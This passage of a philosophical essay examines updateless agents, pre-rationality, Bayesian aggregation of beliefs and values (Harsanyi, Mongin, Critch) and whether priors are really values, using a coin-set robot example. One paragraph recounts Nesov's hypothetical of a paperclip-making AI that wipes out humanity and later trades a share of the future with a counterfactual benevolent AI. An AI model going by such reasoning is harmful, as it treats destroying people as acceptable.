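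One reader replied that updating in the ordinary way is itself a policy, so an updateless agent can adopt it whenever it looks best. The agent could also keep searching for better policies as it gets more time to think. But it would still judge them all by its original prior. If that prior came from a coin toss, as a robot's might, more thinking would only make the robot better at finding the policies that rank highest under O.

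## Coordinated action compared with a changed prior

An updateless agent can coordinate with its counterfactual versions while keeping its own preferences. Dai ended his 2009 discussion of pre-rationality by asking whether this is enough or whether the agent really has to make its preferences pre-rational, a question he couldn't answer.

The two options can be hard to tell apart, because a robot with prior O that reports 0.5 as part of a deal gives the same number as a robot that believes 0.5.

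### Merging as a description

Dai and Nesov had discussed a similar question in June 2009, a few months earlier. Dai began with two agents in the same world who can read each other's programs. If each replaces its own preferences with a common set, expecting the other to do the same, they are in effect cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. An agent could also do this with an agent in another possible world, if each had identified the other. Dai inferred that all sufficiently intelligent and reflective agents, in all possible worlds, should adopt a single compromise set of preferences. He noted that the compromise might not take the form of maximising expected utility.

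Nesov replied that the agents don't need to change their individual preferences. In his view, merging is only a way of looking at agents who cooperate. We can describe three cooperating agents as three agents, as two (a merged pair and the third agent), or as one.

They also discussed how much each agent's preferences should count. Nesov first said that an agent's weight comes from its control over the world, but later said that it depends, loosely, on how likely it was that someone would build an agent with those preferences. In his example, an AI that wipes out humanity to make paperclips might later restore humanity and give it a share of the future, as a trade with the benevolent AI that people could have built instead. The size of the share would depend on how likely people had been to build that benevolent AI.

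A reader objected that we could look further back, to a time when humans might never have evolved. Human preferences would then be a tiny part of all the preferences that might have existed. Nesov answered that an agent cares about counterfactual preferences only to the extent that the agents who hold them would help it in return, and that most of the remote possibilities may average out to nothing specific.

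Dai agreed that probability affects bargaining power, but thought a rule was still needed for turning the agents' probabilities, preferences and resources into a compromise. He asked whether the rule had to be uniquely fair or obvious, so that everyone could accept it without discussion. Nesov had required that cooperation among all the agents improve on anything a smaller group could achieve. This requirement excludes some compromises but usually leaves many.

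If Nesov is right that merging is only a description, Dai's later question may have little substance. But describing several agents as one ordinary rational agent requires a single prior and a single utility function that fit their joint actions. Whether these exist depends on whether the agents want the same things.

### When the versions share a utility function

Suppose both versions of the coin-set robot have the same utility function u, as they do if each values the score of whichever version exists. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy looks better to both versions, each judging by its own prior. Critch (2017) proves in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities.

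The proof treats each policy as a point on a graph, with one party's expected utility on each axis. The parties can randomise between policies, so the points fill a convex region, meaning one without dents. A Pareto optimal policy lies on the upper right edge of this region, where a straight line can touch the region without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the weights.

Let w be the weight on the version with prior O, and let u(s) be the utility of following a given policy in state s. The weighted sum is

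w E_O[u] + (1 − w) E_P[u] = w Σ O(s) u(s) + (1 − w) Σ P(s) u(s)

= Σ [w O(s) + (1 − w) P(s)] u(s).

The expression in square brackets is the linear pool of the two priors, so the sum is the policy's expected utility for a single agent with that pooled prior. Two versions that coordinate on a Pareto optimal policy act as if they had one prior, although neither has changed its own. Nesov's description of them as one agent is exact in this case.

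With w = 0.5, the pool gives heads on coin A a probability of 0.5, so both versions report 0.5. Other weights would also give a Pareto optimal policy. With w = 1, for example, both would report 0.6. But the version with P would refuse that deal, because it expects to score 0.72 with the deal and 0.74 without one. If coin B is fair, both versions gain only when w is between about 0.29 and 0.71.

For the robot's conduct to fit a single prior, its versions must also settle all their decisions in one agreement, using the same weights throughout. Suppose a robot with O could buy a heads ticket for 0.55, while a robot with P would have no such choice. An agent with the pooled prior would refuse, since it values the ticket at 0.5. The robot with O values it at 0.6, and if the versions treat this as a separate decision, the version with P has nothing to offer in return for a refusal. A robot that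 made a new deal for each decision might therefore report 0.5 and also pay 0.55 for the ticket, which is inconsistent with any single prior.

### Learning from repeated tosses

So far, the pool leads to the same report as believing 0.5. The two reports can differ if someone tosses coin A repeatedly and the robot sees the results. Let O now be the theory that every toss has a 0.6 chance of heads, independently of the others, and let P be the same theory with a chance of 0.4. Each version is certain of its own theory, so no results will change its forecast.

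The pool can learn because it starts with a probability of 0.5 on each theory. Each head multiplies the odds on O by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 7 heads and 3 tails, the odds are 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.06 to 1, so the pool gives O a probability of about 0.835. The pool's probability of heads on the next toss is then 0.835 × 0.6 + 0.165 × 0.4, or about 0.567.

| Heads in 10 tosses | Pool's probability for O | Pool's forecast for the next toss | Forecast of a robot that adopted independent tosses at 0.5 |
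|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.165 | 0.433 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.835 | 0.567 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.962 | 0.592 | 0.5 |

The robot in the last column has taken Dai's 0.5 in its simplest form. It believes that heads has a chance of 0.5 on every toss and that the tosses are independent, so it never learns anything from them. (Geometric pooling of O and P over whole sequences of tosses produces exactly this prior.)

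Both versions of the original robot would rather follow the pool than use a fixed forecast of 0.5. The pool's forecast for the eleventh toss has an expected score of about 0.753 under both O's prior and P's prior, compared with 0.750 for the fixed forecast. Each version expects the results to favour its own theory, so each is willing to have the theories weighted by the results.

The result depends on when the versions pool. If they waited until after the ten tosses and then gave their forecasts equal weight, they would get 0.5 again, because O would still forecast 0.6 and P 0.4. The forecast of 0.567 comes from a policy they would have chosen before seeing any tosses.

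Dai's proposal was about one toss, so the figure of 0.5 doesn't determine what the robot should believe about a series. The robot could adopt the pool as its new prior, with a probability of 0.5 for each theory, and it would then make the same forecasts as a robot that only coordinates. Symmetry can't decide between the pool and the fixed 0.5, because exchanging heads with tails leaves both unchanged, but both versions' preference for the pool can decide between them.

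That preference doesn't guarantee that the pool is accurate, because the versions have agreed on how to divide their trust between two theories that may both be false. The pool's forecasts always stay between 0.4 and 0.6, so even after 90 heads in 100 tosses, its probability of heads on the next toss is at most 0.6. If coin A is fair, a robot that adopted a fixed 0.5 will do better on average than the pool.

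### When the versions want different things

Suppose that coin B also sets what the robot values. A robot with prior O cares only about how much money a hospital gets, and a robot with prior P cares only about how much a library gets. Whichever version the programmer builds has £100 to give away, and it can make the gift depend on a single toss of coin A.

Without coordination, each version would give everything to its own charity. Each version expects its charity to get £50 on average, if we treat coin B as still to land. They could both do better if they paid the hospital when coin A lands heads and the library when it lands tails. The hospital would then get £60 on average by O's prior, and the library would get £60 on average by P's prior.

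It is hard to find a single agent who would choose this policy. Let q be the agent's probability of heads, and let h and l be the utilities it assigns to the hospital and the library getting the money. It prefers the policy to the reverse one, which pays the library on heads, if

qh + (1 − q)l > ql + (1 − q)h,

which simplifies to (2q − 1)(h − l) > 0. So the agent must either think heads more likely and prefer the hospital, like the robot with O, or think tails more likely and prefer the library, like the robot with P. An agent that compromised on 0.5, or that cared equally about the two charities, would be indifferent between the policies. Yet both versions strictly prefer the first.

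Economists had already proved general results of this kind. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem covers people who agree on all probabilities. If they and their group all maximise expected utility, and the group respects their unanimous preferences, then the group's utility function is a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem fails when people have different beliefs. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered a group that bases its beliefs only on its members' beliefs and its values only on their values, accepts any belief they all share, and always makes Pareto optimal choices. They proved that such a group must take its beliefs from a single member.

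Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar conclusion using Savage's theory of expected utility. Suppose that the members' preferences and the group's all obey Savage's axioms, and that the group must adopt every strict preference its members share. Then, under some technical conditions, one member is a dictator in the sense that the group copies either their probabilities or their utilities. No group preference can satisfy the stronger requirement that the group also adopt a strict preference held by some members when the rest are indifferent.

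The abstract of an earlier version, *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin 1993), mentions an exception to the second result for members with identical utilities or probabilities. This exception is why the versions of the agent that shared a utility function could act as one.

Dai was therefore right that the compromise might not maximise expected utility. The weighted sum still defines a best policy, but the sum doesn't separate into beliefs and values. With equal weights, a pound for the hospital counts for 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 if coin A lands heads and 0.20 if it lands tails, while a pound for the library counts for 0.20 if heads and 0.30 if tails. The coalition of the two versions seems to value the charities differently depending on how the coin lands, though neither version does.

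One way to avoid the impossibility is to respect fewer unanimous preferences. In 2004, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed that a group must follow its members' unanimous preferences only when they agree on the probabilities that matter to the choice. They showed that the group's utilities and beliefs are then each a weighted average of its members'. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, also requires the group to update as a Bayesian would. He finds that, with only a minimal requirement to respect unanimity, the group must average utilities linearly and beliefs geometrically.

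If the two versions get equal weight, either approach gives them a single prior of 0.5 and equal concern for the charities. But a robot with that prior and those values has no reason to choose the policy both versions wanted. Judged by its original prior, each version would lose the chance to raise its charity's expected share from £50 to £60. So in this case coordinating is different from adopting a common prior, and each version's existing preferences favour coordinating.

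### Influence and prediction

Critch studied the same kind of compromise between parties who actually exist, such as two nations building a powerful AI together or a couple buying a domestic robot. He assumes that the parties have different priors and utility functions, that they know each other's beliefs, and that neither wants to revise its own any further. He asks what policy the machine should follow to be Pareto optimal for them.

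He proves that the machine must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. It must also adjust the parties' weights as it observes the world, multiplying each weight by the probability of the observations under that party's prior. A party whose prior predicts the observations better therefore gains influence over the machine's actions.

In Critch's example, a robot is about to find a cake, which it can split between Alice and Bob or give entirely to one of them. Each gets a utility of 20 from half the cake and 30 from all of it. Alice assigns a 90% chance to the cake looking red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance to it looking green. Bob assigns the reverse. If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice on red and to Bob on green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27.

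Suppose the robot starts with equal weights. If it sees red, Alice's weight rises to 0.9 and Bob's falls to 0.1. Giving Alice the cake is then worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it is worth 20, and giving it to Bob is worth 3, so the robot gives it to Alice. If Alice's weight were instead fixed at r, the robot would compare 30r, 20 and 30(1 − r) whatever colour it saw, and for any r between 1/3 and 2/3 it would always split the cake. Critch shows that with any fixed weight, at least one of them expects less than the 27 they could both expect if the weights changed.

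The same adjustment produced the pool's 0.835 for O after 7 heads in 10 tosses. When the versions had the same utility function, it changed only their joint forecast. If they support different charities, it also affects who gets the money. Suppose they must decide after those ten tosses how a £100 gift should depend on the eleventh. A pound for the hospital counts for 0.835 × 0.6 ≈ 0.50 if the toss lands heads and 0.835 × 0.4 ≈ 0.33 if it lands tails. A pound for the library counts for about 0.07 if it lands heads and 0.10 if it lands tails, so the hospital gets the whole gift either way.

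Critch compares such a policy to a machine that settles bets. If Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen will appear tomorrow and Bob is 80% sure that they won't, both will be glad to have the machine favour Alice if the Horsemen come and Bob if they don't. If the machine could still arrange another bet that both would accept, its policy is not Pareto optimal.

The parties gain from betting only because they disagree, so the agreement gives them no reason to change their beliefs. If one thought the other had useful information, the two might share it first. Critch suggests a party might even give up some weight in return for what the other knows. But the two versions of the coin-set robot have no information to exchange. They can coordinate perfectly on what to do while still disagreeing about coin A.

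Under Critch's theorem, the machine can also be described as a single agent that doesn't know whether to follow Alice's beliefs and values or Bob's. It acts as if a hidden weighted coin had decided this. If the coin picked Alice, her beliefs describe the world and her utility is the one to pursue, and likewise for Bob. Critch calls the coin a fiction. He notes that many people consider it a mistake to mix questions of fact and value in this way, but suggests that it may resemble people's feeling that experience has answered a moral question. The description doesn't contradict Mongin, because it gets a single prior only by adding the fictional coin to the possible states of the world.

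In the coin-set robot's case, this fictional coin is separate from coin B, though the two are easy to confuse. With equal weights, the probability that the fictional coin picks O and coin A lands heads is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and the probability that it picks O and coin A lands tails is 0.20. Hanson's condition required a pre-prior with these same numbers, which the robot couldn't accept. But the robot can still act as if a fictional coin were correlated with coin A, because this only describes a policy. The coordinated robot also never sees the fictional coin, so its probability of heads stays at 0.5 until it has evidence from coin A, whereas Hanson's pre-agent learns its prior and moves to 0.6 or 0.4.

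### Gains that depend on conflicting beliefs

Some economists doubt that a deal is an improvement if people want it only because they disagree about the facts. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, describes a poor country with old traditions and a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Everyone in the poor country wants a bridge between the two countries. Some want it because they expect it to bring in so many goods and people that the old way of life will disappear. The others love the old way of life and support the bridge because they expect it to bring only a little more convenience.

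Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. The two groups agree about the bridge, but they disagree about what it will do and what would be good for the country. He argues that an international organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge, because it would need to rely on the people's reasons, which conflict. The charity policy has the same structure. One version wants the hospital to get the money and thinks heads more likely, while the other wants the library to get it and thinks tails more likely.

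Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, compare two trades. In one, a person who prefers apples trades a banana for an apple with someone who prefers bananas. In the other, Ann and Bill bet a dollar each on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann gives this a probability of 2/3 and Bill 1/3. The trades are mathematically the same, and each side expects to gain in both. The difference is that tastes can't be wrong, while Ann and Bill "cannot both be right" in their beliefs.

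They don't object to every trade between people with different beliefs. Suppose Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 0.9 chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry thinks the chance is only 0.3, but he is willing to put up the $1 million in return for half the profit, because he expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. They would both still want this deal if Barry were as optimistic as Agnes, so it doesn't depend on their disagreement.

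Their test therefore has two parts. Everyone affected must prefer the deal by their own beliefs, and there must also be some single belief that would lead all of them to prefer it if they all held it. The compromises between versions of the robot, and the cake bet, give these results:

| Proposed change | Expected gain for each side by its own prior | Could both gain if they shared a belief? |
|---|---|---|
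| Both versions report 0.5 instead of 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.01 | Yes, whatever they both believed about coin A |
| Both follow the pool instead of a fixed 0.5, with repeated tosses | About 0.003 on the eleventh toss | Yes, for example if both believed O |
| Coin A decides which charity gets £100, instead of each version paying its own | £10 | No, since heads would have to be both more and less likely than tails |
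| Alice and Bob bet the cake instead of splitting it | 7 | No, since red would need a probability above 2/3 and below 1/3 |

The first two changes pass because the versions have the same utility function. If both versions believed O, they would both want any change that is better under O's prior. Any deal that two versions with the same utility function both prefer will therefore pass this test.

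Mongin considered a stricter rule, under which a unanimous preference counts only if people also agree on the rankings of probabilities and utilities behind it. The first compromise would fail this rule, because heads is more likely than tails under O and less likely under P. The rule seems too strict for the robot. The versions can see that the change is worthwhile without settling their disagreement, because the 0.01 gain is the same whatever they believe about coin A.

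Mongin himself used an urn containing mostly black balls and a few white ones to show that even this rule can go wrong. Suppose 10% are white, and two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. We ask each of them for the probability that they drew an even number of white balls between them. A person who drew a white ball will say 0.1. If both say 0.1, the linear pool is also 0.1. But anyone who hears both answers can infer that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even.

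Pooling fails here because each answer carries information that the other person lacks. The coin-set robot avoids this problem because neither 0.6 nor 0.4 carries any information about coin A. But for the same reason, pooling them gives no new evidence that 0.5 is correct. It is only a reasonable way for two versions of the robot to share control when neither has evidence.

### Two versions who can't both be right

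If coin A's chance of heads is fixed, that chance can't be both 0.6 and 0.4, and it may be neither. Suppose it is 0.6. The charity policy then gives the hospital £60 on average and the library £40. The library could have expected £50 without the deal, so the version with P has made a mistake by agreeing to it. The policy only moves money from one charity to the other, so someone who cared equally about both would have no reason to want it.

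This doesn't show that it would be irrational for either version to accept. Mongin's argument is about an observer who has to decide on behalf of a group, and the two versions have no such observer. Each pursues its own goals using its own prior. The objection matters more if the robot already doubts that prior. It expects the extra £10 only because it gives heads a probability of 0.6, and it got that number from coin B. A robot that took Hanson's argument seriously would have to decide whether to keep the 0.6 before counting on the £10.

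Gilboa and colleagues briefly raise the same difficulty, asking whether people who know that their probabilities are unreliable should trust those probabilities enough to maximise expected utility. They answer that perhaps such people should use another model, but they keep the standard one in their own analysis to study the effects of disagreement alone.

Their objection also depends on treating a prior as a belief that can be mistaken. Some theorists treat probabilities only as part of a mathematical description of someone's choices. A prior might instead express how much an agent cares about different possibilities. On either view, the charity policy may involve no mistaken belief, in which case it would be no more suspect than exchanging an apple for a banana. Gilboa and colleagues accept that their analysis is useless to anyone who holds the first view.

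### Does Hanson ask for more than conduct?

Hanson's condition applies to an agent's prior. A robot with O that reports 0.5 as part of a deal hasn't changed its prior. It still uses 0.6 to calculate what the deal is worth, so it still breaks the condition. Even if the two versions made the same choice in every situation, they would not agree in Hanson's sense.

A theorist who infers priors from choices could question this distinction. If the versions share a utility function and have settled all their decisions with one set of weights, then everything they do fits the pooled prior. The theorist could say that the pooled prior is their prior, and that the 0.6 is left over from an earlier step in the calculation. On that view, Dai's two options are the same in this case. But they still differ for the versions that support different charities, because no single prior and utility function describe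 what those versions agreed to do.

Gilboa and colleagues give a reason to think beliefs are more than a summary of choices. If you were considering retiring to Greenland in twenty years and wanted to know how warm it would be, you would ask a climate expert what she thinks, without waiting to see how she bets. Her answer is useful because it is about Greenland. Similarly, if you asked the coordinated robot how likely coin A was to land heads, and it had no deal to honour, it would say 0.6. So Hanson, who also separates beliefs from values, has good reason to want the belief itself to change.

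Facts about the other version also affect the two options differently. The coordinated robot reports 0.5 only because it expects its counterpart to do the same. If it learned that the programmer would have given a robot with prior P a program that never compromises, it would go back to reporting 0.6. But coin B would still be irrelevant to coin A, so Hanson's objection to the 0.6 would remain. Likewise, Riana's machine could refuse to compromise if it found that Sally's would never reciprocate, but this would not change its reasons for trusting its own opinion about lottery tickets.

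A robot that really changed its prior would also find the compromise easier to keep. The robot with O keeps to it only while it remains updateless, but a robot that had come to believe 0.5 would report 0.5 even if it updated in the ordinary way, because it would expect that report to score best. An updateless robot might therefore rewrite its prior to match the pool, so that it wouldn't go back on the compromise later. With a shared utility function, doing this is no worse by the standard the robot used to choose the policy. The versions with different charities would have to write down the policy itself, because a new prior and utility function couldn't reproduce it.

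Coordination can therefore be enough for an agent that wants to satisfy its existing preferences, and is sometimes better than agreement. But it doesn't make the agent pre-rational, because the agent accepts the deal while remaining confident in the prior that Hanson says it should question.

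## Whether the same demand applies to values

Genes and upbringing influence what people want as well as what they believe. If a rational agent has to correct its prior for these accidents, perhaps it has to correct its utility function too. Dai raised this possibility in 2009 as an objection to pre-rationality, because he thought the result would be absurd.

### Dai's reductio

His argument runs as follows:

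1. A rational agent should have the beliefs that its pre-agent would have after learning which prior it got.
2. If so, it should also have the values that its pre-agent would have after learning which utility function it got.
3. Information changes an agent's beliefs, but it doesn't change the agent's utility function.
4. So the pre-agent has the same utility function whatever it learns, and every counterfactual version of the agent must have that utility function too.
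5. But it is absurd to call people irrational just because other genes would have given them other values.

Dai concluded that pre-rationality has a serious problem unless someone can explain why it should apply to priors but not to utility functions. He also mentioned a milder result, that pre-rational agents would have values much less idiosyncratic than ours. One reader was willing to accept the conclusion, "or something like it".

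The demand on values is stricter than the demand on priors. Two versions of the robot could have different priors and still satisfy Hanson's condition if their priors had been set by the reading of a gauge that tested coin A. But if the pre-agent's utility function can't depend on what it learns, no gauge reading could justify giving two versions different utility functions.

We can make the demand less strict by letting the utility function refer to tastes. Suppose a gene determines whether you like tea or coffee, and you value drinking whichever you like. Both versions of you then have the same utility function, although they order different drinks. This doesn't help with the robot whose charity depends on coin B. The version that supports the hospital wants the hospital to have the £100 even in the case where coin B would have made it support the library. A utility function that favoured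 whichever charity the robot liked would misdescribe both versions.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson agreed that we should consider the information in the preferences we were given, but he didn't see why this would lead us all to the same preferences. He said it would be very interesting if Dai could prove something about utility functions like Hanson's results about priors. Dai then offered the extended definition, and Hanson answered that it was far less clear why anyone should satisfy it. Beliefs are about the world, so you don't want them to change when only you change, but it seems reasonable for your values to change with you because they are about you.

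A robot with prior O thinks that if coin B had landed tails, it would have been wrong about coin A. The robot that supports the hospital thinks that if coin B had landed tails, it would have supported the library instead. It would regret the effect on the hospital, but it needn't think it would have been wrong about anything.

This reply works best for tastes. A donor may support the hospital because she thinks it saves more lives per pound than the library, and if an accident gave her that opinion, the accident matters as much as it would for any other belief. Someone who thinks there are moral facts can also hold that caring more about libraries than hospitals is a mistake. For that person, learning that an accident produced a moral conviction could be evidence that the conviction is wrong, as it was for Cohen's view about the analytic/synthetic distinction.

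Dai objected that people's beliefs do change when the people themselves change, even if the outside world stays the same. Under expected utility theory, this is irrational, but so is changing one's values, because decisions made at different times will then conflict. Hanson answered that economists accept that preferences can change with context, including time. He called such conflicts unfortunate but hardly irrational, since one person can want different things at different times, just as two people can at the same time. This surprised Dai, who had always thought of consistency over time as a standard part of individual rationality.

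Suppose you want an orchard this year and will want a lawn next year. You pay £200 to plant the trees now and £200 to remove them next year. Both of your selves might have preferred to plant half the garden and leave it alone. One participant in the discussion argued that there should always be compromise preferences of this kind, and that your present and future selves would all be better off if you bound them to the compromise. Another asked whether you should treat your future selves as your slaves.

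Even if Dai was right about consistency over time, the argument doesn't apply to counterfactual versions of an agent. The gardener wastes money because her later self inherits the garden and undoes her work. The robot that supports the hospital never undoes the work of the robot that supports the library, since only one of them exists. They may still miss a trade that would benefit both, but they can make that trade without sharing any values.

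### Can we tell beliefs from values?

Hanson's reply requires a distinction between beliefs and values, and an agent's choices may not reveal one. The robot with prior O gives heads on coin A a probability of 0.6. Another robot might give heads a probability of 0.5, but care 1.2 times as much as usual about what happens if the coin lands heads and 0.8 times as much if it lands tails. It would weight outcomes after heads by 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 and outcomes after tails by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The first robot uses the same weights, so the two robots make the same choices.

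New evidence doesn't separate them either. Suppose both robots see something that is twice as likely if coin A will land heads. The first robot's probability of heads rises from 0.6 to 0.75. The second's rises from 0.5 to 2/3, and its weights for heads and tails become 2/3 × 1.2 = 0.8 and 1/3 × 0.8 ≈ 0.27. The ratio of heads to tails is 3 to 1 for both robots, so both will pay up to 0.75 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads.

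The second robot has a state-dependent utility function, meaning that how much it values a prize depends on which state of the world is actual. This is common among people. An umbrella is worth more to you if it rains, and money may be worth less if you are too ill to spend it. In 1990, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane explained why such utilities are a problem for anyone who infers probabilities from choices. The usual method assumes that some prizes are worth the same in every state, but you can't tell from the choices which prizes those are.

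Suppose, for example, that a euro will buy either one dollar or two dollars next year, and a trader is indifferent between receiving a euro in the first case and receiving a euro in the second. If we assume that a euro has the same value to her in both cases, we infer that she thinks them equally likely. But a dollar is worth a whole euro in the first case and half a euro in the second, so she will value a dollar in the first case twice as much as one in the second. If we assume instead that a dollar has the same value to her in both cases, we infer from the same choices that she gives the first case a probability of 2/3.

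The coin-set robot could therefore satisfy Hanson's condition without changing anything it does. Both versions could say they give heads a probability of 0.5, which fits a pre-prior where coins A and B are independent. The version that had O would weight outcomes after heads by 1.2 and outcomes after tails by 0.8, and the version that had P would do the reverse. They would then disagree only about values, on which Hanson doesn't ask them to agree. Unless something other than the robot's choices makes one description correct, the condition only requires the robot to describe its beliefs and values differently.

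Hanson does think that something makes one description correct. He attributes patterns of choice to the utility function if changes in the agent explain them, and to the probabilities if changes in what the agent believes about the world explain them. He must mean that we should look at how the agent represents the world. If the programmer stored 0.6 as the robot's answer to the question "How likely is heads?", it is a belief, whatever caused her to store it. If the rule depended instead on whether the agent or the world had changed, the difference between O and P would belong in the utility function, because coin B changed the robot and left coin A as it was. Hanson's own example of the optimistic and pessimistic siblings would then involve no difference in beliefs.

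Dai thought there was a line between the objective and subjective parts of preference, but that it might not fall between the prior and the utility function. He admitted that this idea was vague. In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, he had asked whether the division between beliefs and values was an accident of human evolution rather than a feature of all rational minds. He claimed only that we don't yet understand enough to rule this out, not that it was true or likely.

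The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, using results by the mathematician Ethan Bolker, developed a theory that allows a more limited exchange between beliefs and values. In this theory, every proposition has a probability and a desirability, which measures how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true. Suppose an agent gives heads and tails probabilities of 0.5 each, with a desirability of 1 for heads and −1 for tails. We can multiply each probability by 1 + 0.2 × desirability, and divide each desirability by the same factor. Heads now has a probability of 0.6 and a desirability of about 0.83, while tails has 0.4 and −1.25. The average desirability is still 0, and the agent ranks all propositions as before.

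This transformation raises the probability of good news and lowers that of bad news, or the reverse. It can't change the probability of an event that the agent considers neither good nor bad news. If there is no limit to how good or how bad outcomes can be, it can't change any probability. So it supports the idea that the line is arbitrary less than state-dependent utility does.

*Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* finds that two Bayesians who differ in both beliefs and values can reach a Bayesian compromise that respects their shared preferences only under very restrictive conditions, even when their utilities can depend on the state.

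### Priors as degrees of concern

About a month after his exchange with Hanson, Dai went further and suggested that a prior might itself be a kind of value. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, he compares four accounts of what the weights on possible worlds mean:

| Which possible worlds are real? | What a world's weight measures | Dai's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Only one | Your belief that it is the real one | We know nothing about what determines which world is real |
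| All of them | Your belief that you are in it | Before you observe anything, no world seems likelier than another, but they can't all have equal weight |
| All of them, to different degrees | How real it is | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real |
| All of them | How much you care about it | It seems arbitrary which worlds you care about, but you may be allowed arbitrary values |

Dai's main complaint is that a prior is supposed to represent total ignorance, yet any particular prior contains some information. Suppose a universal computer, one that can run any program, produced the history of the world from random input. This assumption gives simple histories more weight, but the exact weights depend on which universal computer we choose, and we have no evidence to guide that choice.

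Dai argues that we can trust an inherited prior only to the extent that evolution worked like Bayesian updating. Evolution would then have needed its own prior, and we could ask the same question about that one, so it doesn't help much to say that evolution built useful information into our genes. He leans towards the last account in the table because it allows the most arbitrariness.

If Dai is right, it is hard to say what an accidental prior could get wrong. Coin B caused the robot with O to care more about worlds in which coin A lands heads, but the robot hasn't overlooked any fact about coin A. It can still miscalculate what its concerns imply or make inconsistent choices, but neither mistake has anything to do with coin B. Hanson's condition would become a demand about values, and he sees little reason to make such demands.

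The robot's concerns might still be unfair. If people's lives depended on coin A, the robot would care one and a half times as much about people in heads worlds as about people in tails worlds, and its only reason would be how a programmer's coin landed. We might criticise a judge for similar favouritism without accusing her of a false belief. But such criticism is moral, and it assumes the robot ought to be impartial.

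The caring account also makes it harder to criticise Sally's machine, which gave her next lottery ticket a 1/10 chance of winning, because the machine may simply care a great deal about worlds in which Sally wins. Riana's machine could point out that there are a thousand tickets, but Sally's machine could accept this and still care about those worlds as much as before.

One of Dai's readers asked why, in that case, we shouldn't all adopt a "wishful thinking" prior and care only about worlds where everything goes well for us. Dai answered that most of us don't have this prior. We care about other worlds too and want to make decisions that improve them. Changing the prior to feel better would be like changing your utility function to give everything infinite utility.

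He then asked whether the reader would spend all his money on lottery tickets if he were given a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real. If not, he said, the reader already cared more about simple worlds than about worlds arranged to suit him. The reader thought this was a good point, but replied that it left open what he would experience, and that he had tried wishful thinking when he was younger and it had failed.

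Dai's answer explains why people who don't already think wishfully have no reason to start. It doesn't explain what is wrong with people who already do, and he accepted this limitation. On the caring account, choosing the initial weights is a problem for moral philosophy, just as choosing the right utility function is.

### Causes and objects of preference

Harsanyi, whose principle about priors Aumann adopted, argued that people do share preferences at a deeper level. If he was right, the pre-agent might have a utility function that doesn't depend on coin B, and Dai's result would look less absurd.

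To compare how well off different people are, Harsanyi used extended preferences, which rank combinations of circumstances and personal characteristics. For example, you might prefer being a keen gardener with a small plot to being a keen sailor with a leaky boat. Adler (2014) explains in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* that Harsanyi asks you to imagine having the other person's tastes, education and background as well as their circumstances. He then assumes that everyone who does this will arrive at the same ranking.

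He expects agreement because preferences have causes. Anyone subject to all the same influences would have the same preferences, so a single formula, which psychologists could in principle discover, would give any person's preferences from the influences on them. If this formula expresses preferences, it seems to follow that everyone has the same extended preferences.

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that this doesn't follow. He imagines that your preferences between comfort, c, and excitement, e, depend on your age, t. One formula for them is

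U(c, e; t) = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

The semicolon separates the things you have preferences about from the cause of those preferences. Multiplying by 100/t gives another formula,

V(c, e; t) = log c + (100/t − 1) log e.

At any given age, both formulas rank combinations of comfort and excitement in the same way. But suppose you have 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement:

| Age | U | V |
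|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.77 | 18.85 |
| 60 | 3.93 | 6.55 |

U rises with age and V falls, so neither change shows whether you would like to be older. The formulas contain a separate ranking for each age but don't rank the ages themselves. Similarly, Harsanyi's universal formula contains a ranking for each set of causes, and these rankings may differ. Broome prefers an academic's life and characteristics to a financial adviser's because he values contributions to knowledge. He knows that he wouldn't value such contributions if he were a financial adviser, and he expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference.

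Adler also rejects the assumption that everyone's extended preferences agree. He adds that you may be unable to imagine having all of someone else's characteristics, because some of them would make you a different person. This is a problem for any pre-agent that has to imagine becoming a medieval version of you.

A universal formula for the robot and its charities ranks the hospital first if coin B lands heads and the library first if it lands tails. This formula is true of both versions of the robot, but neither version has it as a preference. The pre-agent can't use it to judge whether it would be better for the hospital or the library to get the money. Giving the pre-agent a preference of its own would lead to the same regress as giving it a pre-prior. Broome's argument therefore removes one reason to think that counterfactual versions already share values.

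This objection may also apply to the pre-agent for beliefs, because Hanson's condition seems to make the same mistake. Coin B causes the robot's opinion about coin A, and the condition requires the pre-agent to treat coin B's result as evidence about coin A. In effect, the condition replaces Broome's semicolon with the bar of a conditional probability.

But Broome allows that a cause of preference can also be something we have preferences about, as long as we keep its two roles apart. Coin B likewise has two roles for the robot, as a cause of its opinion about coin A and as something it has opinions about. Hanson requires the two roles to match, and he criticises the robot because they don't. He doesn't make the mistake of inferring from the first role that the robot considers coin B informative. Whether rationality requires the roles to match is still in dispute, and the distinction between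 causes and objects doesn't settle it.

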